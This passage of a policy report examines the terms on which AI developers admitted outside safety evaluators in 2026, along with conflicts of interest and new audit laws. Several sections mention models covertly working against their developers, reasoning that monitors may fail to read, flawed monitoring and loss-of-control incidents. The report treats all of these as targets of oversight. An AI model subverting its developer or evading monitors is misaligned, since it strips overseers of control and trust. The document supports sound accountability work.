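| Acceleration study | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | That it had redacted, and whether findings depended on it |

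The formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public learned. Under those terms, Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review, but it removed nothing, perhaps because a light review of a single document contained little that was secret. It had less power over the acceleration study, but it removed most of the key evidence. When reviewers see more secrets, the developer has more to redact, so deeper access tends to widen the gap between what reviewers know and what the public can check.

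Deep access was still useful because it let METR compare a private risk report with the public one, include unreleased models in its estimate and notice missing transcripts. An evaluator with an ordinary user's account could have done none of this. But the public couldn't recalculate the figures that depended on confidential data, confirm that OpenAI had fixed the flaws in its monitoring, or judge whether Anthropic's redactions went further than safety required.

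### Why these reviews may not be typical

In every case the developer agreed to the review, so the results can't show what reviewers would find at a company that didn't want them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of ten developers have good internal controls and four have poor ones, and that a review finds a serious fault at 10% of the good ones and 60% of the poor ones. Reviewing all ten would find faults at 30% on average. If all six good developers but only one poor one invited reviewers, the rate would be about 17%, which would make the industry look much safer than it is.

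Invited reviews could also be biased the other way, making the industry look worse than it is, if developers mostly call in outsiders after something has gone wrong. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood after an attack had already become public, when refusing would have looked bad. With so few cases, nobody can say which bias is larger.

These reviews contain criticism, which counts in their favour. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that its August report understated the acceleration and that it had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. It did so shortly before a planned stock market listing that could be the largest ever. But the main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, which may frighten safety researchers but please investors. Letting METR publish this is therefore weaker evidence of how Anthropic would handle a finding that was bad for both safety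 and business. The pilot review at OpenAI came closer to such a case because it found security flaws, and the public got only a summary.

Uninvited reviewers might be more willing to criticise, because they would have no invitation to lose, but they might also find less. METR's study depended on two well-informed employees who met with it frequently and collected data for it, and on staff who agreed to be interviewed. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the reviewers needed OpenAI to let them come back twice and to supply the transcripts they had missed. A company forced to admit reviewers could answer each question truthfully and volunteer nothing. Gujarat's inspectors could get round an uncooperative factory by measuring the smoke themselves, but someone investigating how quickly a developer's research is advancing has no comparable measurement to take.

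## The terms on which developers admitted embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

METR's reviews were separate projects, each with its own scope and end date. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged a standing arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, which commits Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to do the same, and Sam Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would.

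Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters. The companies and the evaluators then spent about two months negotiating what these promises meant in practice.

### Why both companies moved in September

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. A developer that slows down loses ground if its rivals secretly keep going, so each has reason to want trusted evaluators inside the others. In October Anthropic added that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything behind its decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show this information to evaluators, who would publish reasoned conclusions.

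OpenAI said that reports from independent assessors would give people a clearer view of how developers manage risks, and that the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets the second statement as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, which goes further than the statement does. The accord can't explain the original pledge either, because Altman made it more than two weeks before the companies signed.

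Observers mostly point to the summer's incidents to explain why developers admitted evaluators. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* notes that Altman's promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field and Anthropic had announced its own programme. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears from employees and others. The timing fits this explanation, since METR and Redwood had published their findings on the attack less than three weeks before the pledges. California's lawsuit against OpenAI can't have started the programme, because evaluators had been negotiating terms since at least early October and the state didn't sue until November. The suit concerned what the state's attorney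 general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

The incidents probably explain only part of this. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had begun the acceleration study with METR earlier in the year. So Anthropic was already interested in outside reviews, and the public alarm may have led it to promise more of them sooner. Altman's quick reply suggests that he didn't want OpenAI to look less open than its closest rival.

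The influence of stock-market plans is harder to assess. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Reuters describes both companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major offerings. Neither company cited this in its announcement as a reason for admitting evaluators. Investors might pay more for a developer with credible outside checks, but a listing also makes any leaked trade secret more costly. Reuters mentions the valuations in connection with trade secrets, so the planned listings may explain the companies' caution over terms better than they explain the pledges.

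### Anthropic's three levels of access

According to Reuters, Anthropic was developing three tiers of evaluator by mid-October. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact confidential material and the evaluators can publicly challenge its redactions. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

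| Evaluator | Who pays | Length | Scope | Access to staff and systems | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment assessments, safeguard tests | More limited than METR's; details undisclosed | More limited than METR's; details undisclosed |
| METR | METR takes no payment from developers | Undisclosed | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with offices, company hardware and roughly the systems that risk assessment teams use | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly |
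| SecureBio | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | First tier; details undisclosed | Needs Anthropic's approval |

METR has by far the best terms. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This encouragement could matter more than the laptops, because an evaluator with full access to a document system still has to know which documents to look for.

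The two news reports differ on the limits. Reuters says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News lists the same three categories as material that Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. If METR can't see the architecture, it may miss risks that depend on it. For example, a new architecture could make a model do more of its reasoning in a form that monitors can't read.

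Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Starting an unfamiliar organisation on a small task is sensible if the worry is a leak, but it also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable, because the company they are evaluating decides whether to expand their role. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for that decision and basing them on security and technical competence.

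### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which had worked with OpenAI before; Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes information. OpenAI's protocols cover matters such as conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

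| Evaluator | Who pays | Length | Scope | Access to staff and systems | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Undisclosed | Four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
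| METR | METR takes no payment from developers | Undisclosed | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment is still under discussion | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; access to staff undisclosed | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information; further terms undisclosed |
| Transluce | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | Six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; researchers to explain them | Controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
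| Goodfire | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems; details undisclosed | Will publish findings as the work proceeds; further terms undisclosed |

Apollo's agreement, from which thezvi quotes at length, sets out four claims for its team of six to examine:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions.
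2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is closer to an audit than most outside testing, because each claim could prove false and Apollo has to say which ones it couldn't assess. The third claim also covers a period that testing before a public release often misses.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence for a conclusion if the evidence is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says to it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

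Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if the logs show the gap, but if nobody kept the logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. Without that, it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects the company against careless remarks and mistaken memories, but it also makes failures harder to report when they are poorly documented.

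Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's limits in unusual detail. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn from this pilot how well OpenAI tests them.

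The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. Transluce therefore has a reader with authority over the managers, which economic models of auditing require and most AI evaluators lack. The public has to trust the committee to act on what it reads.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from auditing. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that could still become part of the developer has a conflict of interest. That conflict matters less if readers treat Goodfire's work as technical help.

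### How the terms compare with published standards

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the evaluators' open letter by mid-October. Besides the letter's conditions on ownership, other business and payment, the signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting these conditions. METR decides its own conclusions, has broad access, and takes no fee. Transluce has editorial control and takes no fee, but its access is narrow. SecureBio doesn't control publication, and Faculty's parent company has other business with Anthropic. Apollo's and Goodfire's payment terms are undisclosed, so readers can't check whether they meet the letter's condition on payment.

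METR proposed more specific terms on 14 October: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, signed a month later, falls short on private interviews. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee would be unlikely to consider that conversation private.

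Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If every embedded evaluator did this, readers could quickly see whether an evaluator had employee-like access or saw only a handful of models. That would make it harder for a developer to gain the credibility of a deep review by commissioning a shallow one. However, disclosure can't directly improve poor terms, such as a narrow assignment.

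METR's access at Anthropic is deep enough for what Brundage and colleagues call frontier AI auditing, but METR still lacks settled standards to audit against. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on alignment tests. By that reasoning, Transluce's review of the tests themselves may be more useful than another round of testing, even though Transluce has limited access.

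### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was also its business partner. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around its Claude models, on which about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained. Accenture therefore has a large practice whose success depends partly on customers trusting the models Faculty evaluates.

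Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, so "independence and transparency are critical". Anthropic argues that Accenture's evaluations will be better because Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI. That is plausible, because a consultant who has installed AI systems in banks and hospitals may know of failures that a laboratory test would miss. Accenture could also draw on DeAngelo's theory to argue that it is too large to depend on one client.

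Neither reply removes the conflict of interest. Accenture's dedicated practice, with tens of thousands of trained staff, is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition on other business. Accenture's size helps less than it would in ordinary auditing because a harsh report could hurt its sales of Claude to many customers at once.

Anthropic's partnership with Faculty can still make models safer if people treat Faculty as a paid contractor that adds staff and expertise. It would be a problem if Anthropic presented Faculty's approval as independent assurance. For now, Anthropic gives its widest access only to METR, which is some evidence that it distinguishes between a contractor and an independent evaluator.

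### METR's ties to Anthropic

On 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, the AI newsletter writer Gyges made a more detailed case for doubts about METR similar to David Sacks's.

Gyges argues that an accounting firm with METR's social ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He writes that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported the organisation from which METR emerged. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. According to Gyges, METR seems to have mostly ended its financial relationship with Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He suspects that the money was always meant for METR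 but concedes that he can't prove it.

METR names companies that have given it access and tokens. Gyges credits METR's candour but points out that tokens are worth money, so refusing fees doesn't make METR financially independent. METR isn't likely to sell the tokens, but it would struggle to analyse thousands of transcripts without them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Embedded evaluators inevitably come close to breaking this rule, since they work in the developer's offices on its computers.

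METR criticised Anthropic's public risk report in the acceleration study. An organisation that wanted only to please its friends could have left that criticism out. This is some evidence against Gyges' claim that METR can't be a meaningful check, though one critical report doesn't show what METR would do with a much more damaging finding.

His other two objections are harder to answer. A team of six can't watch everything that thousands of employees do, so it will have to sample, and how good the sample is will depend partly on what employees choose to mention. METR also has no power beyond publication, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them.

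Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be cheap, and readers could check a list of conflicts instead of arguing about who knows whom. The review wouldn't remove personal ties between METR's staff and Anthropic's, which may be unavoidable in a field this small, but METR could still keep people with close ties to Anthropic's employees off the embedded team.

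### Who should pay for embedded evaluation

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The agreements rely on fees from the developer and the evaluators' own funds, and developers often supply free computing as well. A fee gives the developer leverage, and donations to METR have drawn suspicion because of the donors' investments.

A common fund would let developers pay evaluators without choosing them. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, an average of at least $200 million a year each. In a hypothetical example, six developers each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and support. The fund's $120 million would pay for 240 evaluators, or 40 at each developer, compared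 with METR's six at Anthropic, though finding that many qualified people would be harder than funding them.

Evaluators paid by a fund would also still depend on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the technology company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their "very privileged access". A developer that can still choose its evaluator or refuse to renew the invitation keeps much of its leverage even when somebody else pays. The Gujarat trial is consistent with this, since it combined a pooled fee with random assignment and re-checks.

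If governments funded evaluators, as they fund the British and American institutes, evaluators would not need developers' fees or donations. To work like bank supervision, a publicly funded scheme would also need a right of entry, which those institutes lack.

### The negotiations over editorial control

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, three weeks after Anthropic's Amodei had called for publication without editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position, at least with some evaluators.

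The companies feared that evaluators' staff would carry secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. The first may make employees say less to evaluators, and the second leaves an evaluator with no other developer to work with if the relationship breaks down. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such bar evidently doesn't apply to whole organisations, though it might still apply to individual staff.

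Anthropic replied that Reuters' account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said its previous evaluators control their methods, criteria, conclusions and decisions about what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only redactions of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

These replies narrow the dispute but do not end it, because the information a company considers most valuable is often relevant to judging its models' risks. A developer with no veto can still redact the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader. METR faced this problem in its acceleration study, where Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

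McCandlish says the study was separate from the embedded programme, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything non-public. The new terms let it redact only narrowly defined categories. If these are the categories UA.News lists, they might not cover a training method that speeds up research. Yet McCandlish was still defending such redactions three weeks after Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's first embedded report will show whether the company accepts the narrower right when the evidence is valuable to its competitors.

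### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October while it was negotiating with evaluators. thezvi reports that all three were closely involved in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and that the stated reason for dismissing them was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the attack. Two of the three link their dismissal to how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

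An outsider can't settle the matter without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company that handles dangerous technology needs to enforce confidentiality rules, even against people with good motives. But the same facts could also support the researchers' account, because an employee who helps evaluators see more than managers intended has, in a sense, shared information inappropriately.

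Whoever is right about the dismissals, OpenAI's employees know that three colleagues who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs, and most won't know exactly where those colleagues crossed a line, if they did. The cautious response is to tell an embedded evaluator as little as possible, a possibility thezvi also raises. Permission to talk may not be enough, since many of Boeing's representatives felt pressure despite having a formal duty to the regulator. OpenAI could publish what employees may tell evaluators and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR like colleagues is a partial step in that direction, though such an instruction is easier to trust at a company that hasn't just dismissed people over their work with outsiders.

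### Whether OpenAI has kept the September pledge

Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, so Amodei's own description of embedded evaluation is a fair test.

| What Amodei described | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing presence | No end date announced | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Employee-like access | Roughly that of risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records |
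| Checks on whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Part of the assignment | Not part of any assignment, according to thezvi |
| Assessment of training | Not specified | Part of Apollo's, METR's and Goodfire's work |

Critics focus on the evaluators' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the evaluators' staff and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the terms the article cites come largely from the evaluators'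 own announcements.

Former employees are blunter about the pledge. Korbak called it "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, recalled that during his last week he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the evaluators had to negotiate when Altman had already promised them employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

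OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI calls the work so far a first phase and intends to have Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

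The programme does not meet the pledge as Altman made it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Anthropic gave METR much more despite the same lack of standards, so that lack is a reasonable excuse only for getting details wrong.

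Whether OpenAI kept its pledge is a separate question from whether the programme is valuable. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run and look for failures that the company's monitors missed. thezvi, who says OpenAI hasn't kept its promise, thinks the four organisations were good choices and is glad the work is happening. A focused study of one training run might find more than a small team looking broadly across a large company, but it can't reveal problems in parts of the company that OpenAI left out of scope.

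OpenAI has also released some evidence that doesn't require an embedded evaluator. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time and suggested using perplexity to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. Anyone can analyse the published figures, but only OpenAI can confirm them for models it hasn't released.

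More agreements should follow. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that US officials met the companies that had signed the accord on 3 December, and that the White House said each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. The signatories include Google and Meta, which had made no comparable embedded arrangement before the meeting. Four weeks is very little time to find an evaluator, agree on access and settle publication rights, given that Anthropic and OpenAI took one to two months with organisations they already knew. The announcement doesn't specify how much the auditor must see or what it may publish, so a company could meet the deadline with a much narrower contract than any of the autumn agreements.

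## How laws and political pressure move the choice

At the end of 2026, no American or European rule in force required a frontier developer to hire an outside safety auditor. Illinois has passed a law that will require this from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further. Other rules offer developers a benefit for getting an outside check, or rely on political pressure.

### What the rules require

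The European Union's AI Act imposes no general duty to audit general-purpose models. *AI Audits*, a legal memo with sources up to September 2025, explains that a voluntary Code of Practice, signed by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, provides for outside checks instead. A signatory's report on a model should include any available results from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why there are none. Commitment 8 of the Code also calls for internal assurance, so the Code supports both internal and external checks. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act, but it gives a developer more legal certainty than devising its own approach.

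Lawmakers removed similar audit requirements from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before the bills passed. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that legislators dropped this requirement, among other changes, "to address opposition concerns". Both laws still require developers to publish safety information.

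Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, enacted in the summer of 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts.

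California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that the bill failed. The discrepancy may come from the bill's many drafts. The version that AI Frontiers describes, which included a shield against lawsuits, was dropped, and a milder one passed.

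The final version of SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems with a government's approval. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to have an independent audit, although a CBS News headline described the two laws as "requiring independent audits".

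AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit of large developers and, for the very largest, continuing assessment by a federally licensed IVO as well. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

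In the table, a dash means that the column doesn't apply or that the terms are unspecified.

| Rule | Who must be checked | By whom | Who selects and pays | Who reads the report | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody by law; signatories include outside results or explain their absence | External evaluators and security reviewers, plus internal assurance | The developer | EU and national authorities | An easier way to show compliance with the AI Act |
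| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody | — | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Independent third party | The developer | State officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | Compliance with the law |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | State-designated IVO | The developer | The developer; no duty to publish | The audit is relevant evidence in court |
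| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditor | The developer | The developer | — |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Up to five state-approved IVOs | The developer | — | Some help in court |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Third party | The developer | Federal officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | National rules in place of some state ones |
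| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Federally licensed IVO | The developer | The Commerce Department and the developer | National rules in place of some state ones |
| White House Accord | Signatories, by voluntary pledge | External auditor or evaluator | The developer | — | Political goodwill |

The developer selects and pays the auditor in every row that involves an external one. These rules therefore affect whether a developer hires an external auditor, and sometimes what that auditor must see and publish, but they leave the relationship between auditor and client largely unchanged.

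### A duty to hire an outsider

A legal duty to undergo external review applies even to developers that would never invite a reviewer, which METR's voluntary reviews could not cover. From 2028, Illinois will require every developer covered by its law to use an external auditor.

But a developer that hires an auditor only because it has to may want the cheapest one the law accepts, as many factories in Gujarat did. Illinois sets a minimum by requiring expertise and independence. According to *SB 813* (2026), a comparison of several states' bills by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Illinois also makes auditors describe their methods, the information they reviewed and their procedures for managing conflicts of interest. If these details are not redacted, readers will be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, which was often impossible under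 New York City's hiring law.

What the auditor checks matters as much. Illinois auditors check compliance, including whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Suppose one developer promises ten tests for biological risk before each release and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both. The second gets the cleaner report although it tested far less. Illinois limits this problem by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but a developer can still cover a subject with a vague promise that is hard to break.

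Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization (IVO) would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance and monitoring are adequate. The bill calls risk reduction acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. The principle is sensible, but the test is loose, because an IVO that accepted a developer's forecast of enormous benefits could approve almost any risk.

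Other parts of the bill favour real scrutiny:

- The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months.
- It sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer less chance to soften the wording before officials see it.
- Its work covers models that the developer uses only internally.
- It must describe any material limit on its access.

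A yearly audit alone would be slow for this industry. Gomez and colleagues gave an interval of about 110 days between major releases, at which rate a developer would release roughly three models between audits. The delay matters less for a review of governance than for a test of a particular model.

The bill would also give auditors a right of access to records, systems and staff, though a developer could make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details before publication, but it would have to justify each redaction. The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would see the redacted material. Under its audit clause, the Commerce Department would receive the redacted report, but under its clause on redactions, the developer would have to give the government an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions.

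Illinois also strengthens in-house checking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. The company must update them monthly and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. Boeing's representatives had information that never reached the regulator. This channel wouldn't necessarily get such information to a regulator, but it would make it harder for directors to claim they hadn't been told.

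### A reward in court

A government can reward developers for getting an audit instead of requiring one. An early draft of SB 813 would have helped developers sued for injury or property damage, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a private body accredited by the state had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the person suing would have had to prove otherwise.

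Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This gives the developer less but may create a better incentive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict audit costs 10 and a lenient one costs 2.

| | Strict audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in damages if courts treat all certificates alike | 20 | 20 |
| **Net gain** | **10** | **18** |
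| Saving if courts discount weak audits | 20 | 5 |
| **Net gain** | **10** | **3** |

A developer does best with a lenient auditor if every certificate has the same legal effect, but is better off with a strict one if an injured person's lawyers can show a jury how little the auditor examined. The early draft's presumption was rebuttable, so courts could have questioned a bad certificate under that version too, but the victim would have had the burden of challenging it.

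This advantage depends on courts being able to recognise a weak audit, which is difficult without settled standards. The wording also refers to whether an audit took place, not to what it found. A judge will have to decide how much credit to give a developer that did not fix a serious fault its auditor reported.

A reward for audits also attracts developers that expect good results, while those that expect bad results may not want a written record of them. New York employers have paid for bias audits and kept them private, and SB 813 lets developers do the same. A government that wants to know about the most dangerous developer therefore needs to require audits as well as reward them.

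AB 1405 supplies some of the quality control. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, and for 12 months it can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). This resembles the cooling-off period that Gomez and colleagues suggested for internal auditors. The law is weaker on auditors who move to the companies they audit. Drafts would have stopped them from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final law stops them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors who hope to work for a developer later therefore have a reason to be agreeable during the audit.

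### Pressure without a new law

In the one-page White House Accord of 29 September 2026, companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord also makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. CNBC reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

On those terms, a company's easiest response is to sign a contract quickly and announce it. The later deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor adds to the incentive to do so. A company would lose little by doing the minimum unless officials or customers ask what its auditor saw.

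Pressure can also lead developers to give auditors more access than the law requires. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic gave METR better access than any statute in the table would have guaranteed. But developers may stop giving voluntary access once the alarm that prompted it fades.

Government investigators can demand records and look for evidence that an invited evaluator would never see, although usually only after something has gone wrong. In September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was examining AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may also reveal internal records.

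An investigation or lawsuit could push a developer toward either external or in-house auditors. A company under investigation may commission an outside review to show that it takes safety seriously. It may also keep the most sensitive checks in-house, under its lawyers' supervision, for fear that the other side will use an outside reviewer's report in court. If a court order or settlement in the California case required an outside monitor, OpenAI would have a duty that its rivals didn't.

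The threat of a stricter law also puts pressure on developers. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to speed up parts of SB 813 and AB 1405 by about a year, Mondaq reports. His order also raised the possibility of placing independent verification organisations on site at frontier developers. A developer might respond by improving its own evaluation programme so that a law looks unnecessary. Whether that leads to real scrutiny depends on how closely the officials threatening the law examine the programme.

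### How to test for capture

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and both California laws. Companies don't usually welcome regulation, so their support is a reason to suspect that these laws serve their own interests.

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the classic account of why that might happen. He argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. A few large companies have much to gain from a rule and can organise easily, while each member of the public has too little at stake to pay attention.

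That theory makes capture plausible but doesn't show that it has happened in a particular case. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought this change and plausibly caused it. They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation less useful but still better than none.

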